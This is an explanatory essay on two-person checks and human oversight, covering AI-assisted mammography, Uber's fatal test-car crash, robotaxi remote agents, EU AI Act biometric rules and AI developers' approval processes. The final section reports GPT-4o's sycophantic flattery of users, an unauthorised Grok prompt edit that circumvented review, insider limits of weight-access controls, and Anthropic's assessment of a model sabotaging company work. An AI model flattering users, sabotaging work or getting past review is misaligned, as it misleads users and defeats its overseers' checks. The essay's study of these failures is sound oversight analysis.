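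Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on those cancer cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That change seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection, so the readers may have seen many of the same spots and judged them harmless because the AI had not marked them. When the AI wrongly marked healthy breasts, readers cleared more of those women than they had alone, so they were not simply following the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want AI developers to focus on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

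The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included AI errors in almost half the test cases. In ordinary use the AI is right far more often, and its help can outweigh its harm. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports that readers of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, were more accurate on average with AI than without it.

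Even helpful advice from an AI can make a radiologist's judgment less independent. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working alone caught 84% of cancers and cleared 67% of healthy women, in a test where half the women had cancer. The AI alone caught 69% and cleared 96%. With the AI's support, the radiologists caught 78% and cleared 85%, which moved them towards the AI on both measures. They raised far fewer false alarms but missed some cancers that they would have caught on their own.

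Asking radiologists to judge first may not be enough to prevent this. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends it as the cheapest protection available in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, but his own experiment gives the idea little support. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted some of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they had already given their own verdict, they still switched to the wrong answer in 33.9%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Showing which part of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. Judging first helped the trainee teachers much more. A one-category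 shift may be too small to make a radiologist suspicious.

German radiologists have used a different arrangement in routine screening. If a radiologist judges a mammogram normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert prompts the radiologist to look again. In the study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists accepted 1,077 such alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because the alert appears only after a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal, it cannot lead them to reverse a correct recall. A radiologist who counts on the alert might still look less carefully the first time.

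### When an AI reader adds independence

Replacing one radiologist with an AI makes the two readings more independent if the AI and the remaining radiologist read separately. Their errors then overlap less than those of two people with similar training, which is why a flag shared by the AI and one radiologist was such good evidence of cancer in ScreenTrustCAD. This smaller overlap also partly explains the larger number of arbitrations in London, since readers who make different mistakes disagree more often.

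The two readings are no longer independent if the only human reader sees the AI's output while reading. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in ten. Based on the medians from the English eye-tracking experiment, a radiologist reading without the AI would catch 71% of the cancers it missed, so the pair would miss 2.9% of all cancers. A radiologist who had seen the AI's marks would catch only 39%, and the pair would miss 6.1%.

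In the MASAI trial, one radiologist with AI support read most women's scans, and this approach found more cancers than two radiologists did. Losing some independence can therefore be worthwhile if the AI is good enough. But the trial had no group in which the AI and one radiologist read separately, so it can't show whether that would have done better still. Separate reading would also need arbitrators who can recognise when the AI's flag is correct, or a rule that lets its most confident flags bypass them. Warren and colleagues suggest such a rule as one option.

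A screening programme that uses the same AI everywhere also faces a new common-mode error, because every copy of the AI has the same weaknesses, while human readers' weaknesses differ from one hospital to the next. Siemens machines make up 16% of those in the English programme but produced only 0.9% of the images that Google used to train its AI. On Siemens images, the share of cancers caught was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI arrangement than with two human readers. This difference is based on only 35 cancers and could be due to chance, but a real weakness of this kind would affect every centre that used both Siemens machines and the AI.

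## Uber's test car: two safety operators reduced to one

In autumn 2017, after fitting its self-driving test cars with a simpler tablet computer, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. About five months later, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers both the crash and the staffing change.

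### What the two operators did

The operator in the driver's seat watched the road and the car's behaviour, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, ready to take control. The other operator sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted ("tagged") unusual events for the engineers. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that this co-pilot watched for abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the base. Operators trained for both seats.

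In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do everything, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe, and with one per car they could cover twice as many hours of driving.

The remaining operator still had to monitor the car and intervene in emergencies, but now also had to tag outside events, strange behaviour by the car and equipment faults. Each tag took one or two touches on a tablet while the car was moving. After an operator took over from the software, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds for recording whether the situation had been hazardous. The merged job therefore required the only person watching the road to look away from it now and then.

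Days after the crash, The New York Times reported that some employees had warned managers that operators working alone would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving. An Uber spokesman told the newspaper that the second person had been there to handle data, not for safety. The co-pilot's duties only partly fit his account, since they included calling out road signs and looking for abnormal driving, which also involve watching the road.

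### The crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

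The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave her no warning that it had begun. When the second was up, the software could no longer avoid the crash with the braking force Uber allowed it. It was designed to slow the car gradually in that situation and sound an alert, which came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had left emergency braking in such cases to the operator.

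The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up about one second before. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show that she last touched it about 19 minutes before the crash, so the tagging that Uber had added to her job was not distracting her at the time. If merging the two jobs contributed to the crash, the more likely reason is that nobody was sitting next to her.

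### The other missing safeguards

Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber's setup switched this off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved, assuming Volvo's sensors worked perfectly. The automatic braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

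Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

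Uber's self-driving division had a technical team working on system safety, but no separate division or manager for the safety of its road tests. The head of operations did the safety manager's job without experience in safety management, so the person in charge of running the tests also had to judge whether they were safe. This merging of roles may have mattered more than the merging of the two operators' roles inside the car, because an independent safety manager could have challenged the switch to a single operator.

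Each of these gaps was tolerable only if the operator paid attention, so her distraction exposed all of them at once.

### Would a second operator have prevented the crash?

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining operator, taken away a layer of protection and worsened the harm from Uber's weak supervision. It did not find that a second operator would have prevented Herzberg's death.

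A co-pilot could have helped by seeing Herzberg in time, but this would have been difficult. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and someone had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to stop short of her. In that time the co-pilot would have had to notice her and shout, and the driver would have had to look up, understand and brake. The co-pilot would also have had a laptop to attend to, and a second person with a side task made no significant difference in the flight simulator.

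Noticing the phone would have been much easier. Suppose a co-pilot had glanced at the driver at ten random moments during the trip. The driver was looking down 34% of the time, so the chance of catching her at it at least once is:

1 − 0.66^10 ≈ 98%

Herzberg was in view for a few seconds, whereas the driver's habit lasted more than half an hour. The driver might also never have started the show if a colleague had been beside her. The NTSB similarly describes the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

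A second operator would probably have prevented this crash, mainly by keeping the driver off her phone. A colleague might have tolerated the phone, as officers at Malmstrom tolerated cheating. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, but nobody had ever reported this driver, and some of the 18 violations may date from the months when cars still carried two people. Still, someone sitting in a moving car has a stronger reason to object to the driver watching television than an officer has to report a colleague's cheating.

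### Who took the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving software because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of its operators, and a lack of adequate ways to deal with their automation complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation department did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

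Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, typically because it rarely fails. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that Uber had become complacent too, because it removed the second operator when the tests seemed to be going well.

Critics have argued that the verdict puts too much blame on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, and others have applied the term to this crash. The NTSB's own analysis partly supports the critics. It says that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures, and Uber's safety plan depended on a person doing that. Uber had also caught 18 operators using their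 phones, so it had reason to know that the problem was not confined to one employee. But the operator in this crash broke a rule she had been taught, and an attentive driver could probably have stopped the car.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, but a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide the following year. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on a company phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

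### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in every car. The person in the driver's seat now only monitors the car and takes over when necessary. The person in the passenger seat handles tagging and is also explicitly required to act as a second monitor, which resolves the earlier ambiguity about whether that person has a safety role.

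When the driver looks away for several seconds, a new camera system sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor. Nobody may spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and set up a safety department independent of the teams that develop and test the cars.

The NTSB said the second operator and the camera together begin to address the weak oversight. The camera may be more dependable at catching a distracted driver, because it checks constantly, and a colleague might overlook a lapse out of friendship. But a second operator might also spot a pedestrian whom both the driver and the software have missed, which the camera cannot do.

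### One remote worker for dozens of cars

Many robotaxis now carry no operator and rely on remote agents when they need help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, though some of the fleet will be parked or charging. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 3,500 by June, which would mean 50 vehicles per agent if Waymo had added no agents.

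Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to the website Human Progress. It reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai had one operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed to have one for every 30 by the end of that year.

These ratios are not comparable with Uber's one operator per car, because Uber's operator had to watch all the time and act without being asked. Waymo's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer questions from a car, usually within seconds, and then take the next request from another car. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks and bought Uber's self-driving division after the crash. Aurora's staff can advise a truck but cannot drive it, and the truck should pull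 over safely if nobody answers.

A remote agent of this kind could not have saved Herzberg. Uber's software did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, so any request for help would have come too late. The arrangement depends on the car's software detecting when it needs help and handling sudden dangers alone.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether companies employ enough remote agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he asked about their remote staff refused to say how often their vehicles need help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo also treated its ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that no federal standards govern the work and that Markey has asked the road safety regulator to investigate.

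An average ratio can also hide a shortage, because cars in the same city often have problems at the same time. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 that forced Pony.ai's robotaxis to the side of the road. A remote worker spent several hours moving between cars, checking that each had stopped safely and calling the passengers.

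The companies told Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice, which would make the car a second check on the agent. That check failed in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote agent a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt. Markey's report suggested that the agent might have lacked an American driving licence or seen outdated images. But the agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines does not explain the mistake. The software had sent the question because its own reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the wrong answer.

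## The EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will apply to systems that identify people by their faces, voices or other physical features. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation that uses such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The supplier must build in safeguards that ensure this, or specify them for the user to put in place.

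### Which systems the rule covers

The rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means finding out who somebody is by comparing their biometric data with a database, without their active involvement. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a stadium where wall and ceiling cameras record an incident and staff then search a database for the offenders' faces. Software that identifies a burglar from a private security camera or a speaker from a recording also counts.

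Article 14(5) does not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks that the person is its owner. It also doesn't cover a camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans, because people have to step in front of it to get in. That camera can still mistake an innocent fan for a banned one, and Article 14(5) does not require two people to confirm the match before the stadium turns the fan away.

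The Commission is also writing guidelines on which systems are "high-risk" and so must meet the Act's oversight requirements. It published a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, involving people does not take a system out of this category under the draft, so a company can't avoid the rules by pointing out that its staff check every match. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) do not cover how two people should check a match. The Commission must issue separate guidance on the oversight requirements.

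### When the rule applies, and who can escape it

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were running late.

A system already on the market by then falls under the rule only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. According to the regulation's preamble, companies may keep selling new copies of an old model as long as its design stays the same. In 2029, a private stadium could therefore install a face-search model first sold in 2027 and never need a second person to check its matches.

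Police forces and border agencies may be exempt from the rule. The exemption covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. A law has to provide for the exemption, but each country can decide for its own police.

An exception makes sense when officers looking for an armed man have no time to find a colleague, or when a small border post has only one person on duty at night. But the wording does not limit the exception to emergencies or small posts. A government could try to exempt detectives who spend weeks on old camera footage, even though a wrong match there can put an innocent person in jail. Article 26 of the Act offers some protection in such cases by forbidding police to take a decision that harms someone legally based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded material.

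### What "separately" requires

According to *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law.

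The FBI's handling of the Mayfield fingerprint would probably have met that standard, because the second examiner compared the prints himself, although he knew the first examiner's verdict.

Suppose a stadium's security staff want to identify a man who threw a flare. The system proposes a season-ticket holder, with a similarity score of 94 out of 100. One officer compares the two faces and confirms the match. A second officer then opens the same screen, which shows the faces, the score and the first officer's confirmation, and confirms it too. Whether this is lawful depends on what "separately" means:

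| Possible meaning of "separately" | What the second officer has to do | Does the stadium comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people each give an approval | Record a confirmation personally | Yes |
| Two people each examine the match | Compare the faces before confirming | Only if the officer really compared them |
| Neither person influences the other | Compare the faces without knowing the first verdict | No |
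| Neither the colleague nor the score influences the officer | Compare the faces without knowing the verdict or the score | No |

The most natural reading of the rule is that each person has to examine the match. An officer can approve a match without checking it, so the word "verified" would add nothing if two approvals were enough. This reading does not require blind review.

The argument for blind review rests on the purpose of the rule. The EU's lawmakers wanted two people because an incorrect match has serious consequences for the person concerned, and a second officer who tends to follow the first does little to prevent that error. However, the lawmakers could have written "without knowledge of each other's conclusions" into the rule and didn't. They also warned against unnecessary burdens, but hiding the first officer's verdict until the second has answered is hardly a burden, since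 it takes one change to the software.

The Act is harder to read as requiring officers to work without the score. They have to verify an identification the system has made, so they know it proposed this person, and under Article 14 overseers should also be able to interpret a system's output. A stadium could still have its officers record a judgment before they see the score. Since the rule does not apply yet, no court has had to decide whether an organisation complied with it.

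If the second officer sometimes copies the first, the pair could confirm many more wrong matches than two independent officers would. Suppose each officer alone would confirm one wrong match in ten. If the second copies the first in half of all cases, the pair will confirm 5.5% of wrong matches, instead of 1%. The logs would look the same whether or not the second officer copied, with two names and two times next to each match. To be useful, they would also have to record whether the second officer had seen the first verdict, and managers would have to check how often second officers refuse to confirm a match.

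### Competence, and the authority to refuse

The Act doesn't define the competence that the two people need, but Article 14 requires that the overseers of any high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse what it produces. For a face match, this should include knowing that a search of a large database tends to turn up lookalikes, and that a score of 94 does not mean a 94% chance that the match is correct.

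Overseers have little real authority unless they can refuse to approve what a system produces. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) gives examples of overseers who had this authority only on paper. In Poland, a system sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they would get. Job centre staff could overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared questions from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees were supposed to review the debt notices that a computer produced for welfare recipients, but many approved them without a proper review because management set targets for the number of notices.

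A second approver would have added little in either case, since both approvers would have answered to the same managers.

The EDPS distinguishes two ways to organise a two-person check. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can decide at the same time without knowing each other's decision. The EDPS considers the first method well suited to cases with time for careful review, and the second to fast, safety-critical work such as air traffic control. The Mayfield case is a reason to doubt the advice about the first method, since the FBI's unit chief had days to look at the fingerprint and still deferred to his colleagues. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so the paper does not settle what "separately" means in the Act.

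### Laux's case for distrusting the overseers

In a 2023 article, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute argued that lawmakers should expect overseers to fail. He wrote that overseers may lack the necessary skill or have incentives to do the job badly, and that institutions should guard against both. He took the idea from theories of democracy, which hold that citizens can reasonably trust a government when its institutions assume that officials may be biased or selfish, and let others check and challenge them.

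The EDPS summarises the six principles that Laux derives from this. Overseers should serve limited terms or rotate, so that they do not come to share the interests of the supplier or their employer. Several people or bodies should take part in a decision, so that one person's bias or bad incentive has less effect. Each institution should have a narrow mandate, so that none gains too much power. People affected by a decision should be able to challenge it in court, which gives overseers and their employers a reason to be careful. Organisations should have to justify using the system at all, and should publish how their oversight works and how well it does in tests.

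Article 14(5) adopts one of these ideas, the involvement of several people, but omits most of the safeguards that would keep them independent of each other. It does not specify who chooses the second person or how long the same two may work together. Both of the stadium's officers could work for a security company that wants to show results to its client. Applying Laux's argument might mean drawing the second officer at random from another site, changing the pairs often, and publishing how many matches second officers reject.

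One objection is that these measures cannot correct an organisation whose shared norms are the problem. The EDPS cites research suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail under those conditions. It also describes an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a version of the AI designed to reduce discrimination than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Rotating such people among themselves would change little. Applying Laux's principles would require bringing in outsiders, which is part of the purpose of the right to go to court.

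Another objection is that involving more people does not make them more competent, and rotating them loses some experience. Laux accepts that distrust would not remove all risk from AI systems. He describes his principles as "a general scaffolding" on which organisations can build arrangements that suit them.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism of Article 14. They think EU law pays too much attention to people at the end of a process, and they call it "trivial monitoring" when a person can only let a system's result through or stop it. Someone who confirms or rejects a single proposed match is in roughly that position. Chiodo and colleagues would prefer the system and the person to exchange questions and answers, although they concede that this makes it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake.

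Their advice suits the first officer better than the second. The first officer might well find better candidates if they could mark unclear parts of the image and search again. But the more the second officer takes part in the search, the more they will share the assumptions behind it, and a second check is most useful when the checker had no part in producing the result.

### Checklists or tests

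Supervisors will also have to decide what counts as proof that two people have really checked a match. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) frames the choice as one between simple checklists and expensive experiments on whether oversight works. On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute in February 2026, Laux gave the example of a company that hands an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to say it has instructed them. He said somebody would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked, but acknowledged that such tests are slower and more expensive than checklists. He also noted that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, so a check that exists only on paper can do harm.

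Testing pairs of officers need not be very expensive. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and shows the screeners at once whether they caught them. A stadium could likewise mix deliberate false matches into the face matches its officers review, using pairs of lookalikes known to be different people.

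About 100 of these wrong matches would be enough to reveal serious deference. Under the same assumptions, the chance that two blind officers would both confirm four or more of them is only about 2%. If the second officer followed the first in half of all cases, the chance would be about 80%.

### Three reviewers in Detroit

In 2019, Detroit's police adopted a stricter rule than the EU's, under which a second examiner and a supervisor had to agree with a facial recognition match before detectives received it as a lead. The rule was in force in February 2023, when officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Facial recognition had produced her name, and the victim had then picked her photograph from a lineup.

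An earlier case followed the same steps. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, based on a search the state police had run before the new policy existed. A security contractor had picked him from a lineup, but she had seen the thief only on video.

The lineups did not provide the independent confirmation they seemed to. Facial recognition selects people because they look like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them among five strangers is likely to choose that person, guilty or not. More examiners would not have solved this, because they too can only judge how alike two faces are.

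Williams sued the city, and under their June 2024 settlement, Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone or on a lineup that follows directly from it. Before they put someone the software has identified as a possible match into a lineup, they must have other reliable evidence connecting that person to the crime.

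## AI developers: who approves changes and releases

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how many people must approve a change to a model and who judges whether the model is safe to release. Most of what outsiders know about these approvals comes from the companies' own statements. Two of the most informative statements, from xAI and OpenAI, explain failures.

### Two unauthorised changes to Grok

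Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited this prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, somebody "circumvented" it. xAI did not say who had done this or how. Its wording suggests that the edit skipped the review altogether, and not that a colleague approved it without reading it. If so, xAI had a rule that two people should take part but nothing that stopped one person from acting alone. A missile officer who wants to skip the second key can't reach the second slot.

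It was also the second such incident in about three months. xAI had blamed an unauthorised modification for biased answers in February (The Decoder, 2025). Either the company had not fixed the weakness that allowed the first change, or someone found another one.

xAI promised three changes. One was to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports. If software enforces those checks, this is the most important change, because it turns a custom into a real two-person rule. Another was to publish Grok's prompts and invite comments from the public. Outside readers have no colleagues at xAI to protect, but they see a change only once it is public, and they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. In May, users needed no published prompt to notice that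 something was wrong. A subtler edit could have lasted much longer. The company also promised a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems miss, which could shorten such incidents but would not prevent them.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company's reviewers had examined the change, but the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that it was behaving badly, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

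OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. Staff ran it on standard sets of test questions. Experienced employees talked to it at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests, which could block a launch, checked mainly whether the model might help malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test).

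The test questions and the A/B test gave good results. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the test results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users seemed to like it.

By this account, OpenAI trusted its test results over its testers' judgment. Nothing in it suggests that the testers gave way to a senior colleague or kept quiet. But the company does not say who made the decision or how the discussion went, so its account doesn't rule out that seniority played a part. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) drew the same lesson, writing that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

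The A/B test results deserved less trust than they got, because the test measured success partly by the same kind of user rating that the model was trained on. The update used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped make the model more agreeable. A model that learns to please users will do well on a test of whether it pleases them, so the test could miss much the same problems as the training. Among the reviewers, only the expert testers used a different kind of evidence.

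There was a case for OpenAI's decision at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that new models often seem strange in ways that are very hard to identify, so relying on impressions feels risky. If testers object to many good updates, a company that always obeys them will release very little.

How much an objection should count depends on the testers' record. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and that testers object to 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. When they object, the chance that the update is bad rises from 10% to:

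0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

If flattering models do as well in A/B tests as good ones, a good A/B result leaves the chance of a bad update at 25%, and if they do better, it raises that chance. A 25% chance is a strong reason to spend another week investigating, though perhaps not to abandon the update. OpenAI could estimate these rates by recording every objection from testers and checking later whether it was right.

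OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. The promise gives testers something closer to a veto, though the company still decides when to keep it.

### Two people to open the model weights

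A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model on other computers, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company guards the weights of its Claude models with what it calls two-party control. An employee who needs access has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

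These controls mainly protect against stolen accounts. A hacker who tricks one employee into revealing a password still needs the physical key and a second employee's approval. The time limit leaves fewer open permissions to steal and makes unusual access easier to spot.

Anthropic's standard aims to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", whom it defines as people without any access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access or can request temporary access, so it doesn't aim to stop the people who can use the two-party system. That system should still make it harder for one of them to steal the weights alone, but two who colluded could approve each other's requests.

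Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, a control that does not depend on the approvers' honesty. Because the weights are very large files, copying them out under such a limit takes long enough to give security staff time to notice. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 12 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and did not publish them. It expected to lower them until even an attacker with deep access to its systems would struggle to get the weights out undetected.

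The report does not include how often the second person refuses a request, so outsiders can't tell whether approvers examine the reasons or approve requests without checking them. Anthropic could find out by sending approvers fake requests with poor justifications, a form of seeded error. Anthropic also wrote that it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. The Grok incidents suggest that exceptions and bypasses deserve as much attention as approvals.

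### One company builds, tests and judges

These controls cover particular actions, but the larger decision is whether a model is safe enough to use. The same company usually builds the model, tests it, writes the safety standard and decides whether the model meets it. Even if different employees do each job, they all answer to the same leaders, so this is role collapse at the level of the organisation. Musk has reportedly gone further. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recalls him saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. In *Lacey*, sharing responsibility for the citations among everyone meant that nobody took it.

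Of the AI developers, Anthropic has published the most about how it reviews its own safety claims, which also makes it the easiest to criticise. In a 2025 trial run, it assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise cause a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the assessment, as did METR, an outside evaluator of AI models. According to Anthropic (2025), both teams could read the passages left out of the public version. The writers did not accept every criticism, but they published the report with both reviews instead of waiting for everyone to agree, as Anthropic (2025) explains on its research blog. This kept the disagreements on record, whereas the FBI's laboratory used to settle a verifier's doubts privately.

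METR's review was thorough but not blind. The material it received included written answers, interviews with key employees and the internal team's draft review (METR 2025). When METR examined the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it again saw a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions (METR 2026). Reading a colleague's review saves time and points to problems that an outsider might miss, but the second reviewer also learns which problems the first one thought important. METR could get most of the benefit of both blind and informed review by writing down its own criticisms before it opened the internal review.

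### Sixteen employees as evidence of safety

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated research. If an AI could do the work of AI researchers, it might speed up progress so much that safety work could not keep up. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had already reached the top scores on most of the tests meant to measure this ability, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

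METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a survey of 16 employees whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero. Even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", the result would not have shown that the risk was very low.

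Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR called the statement inaccurate.

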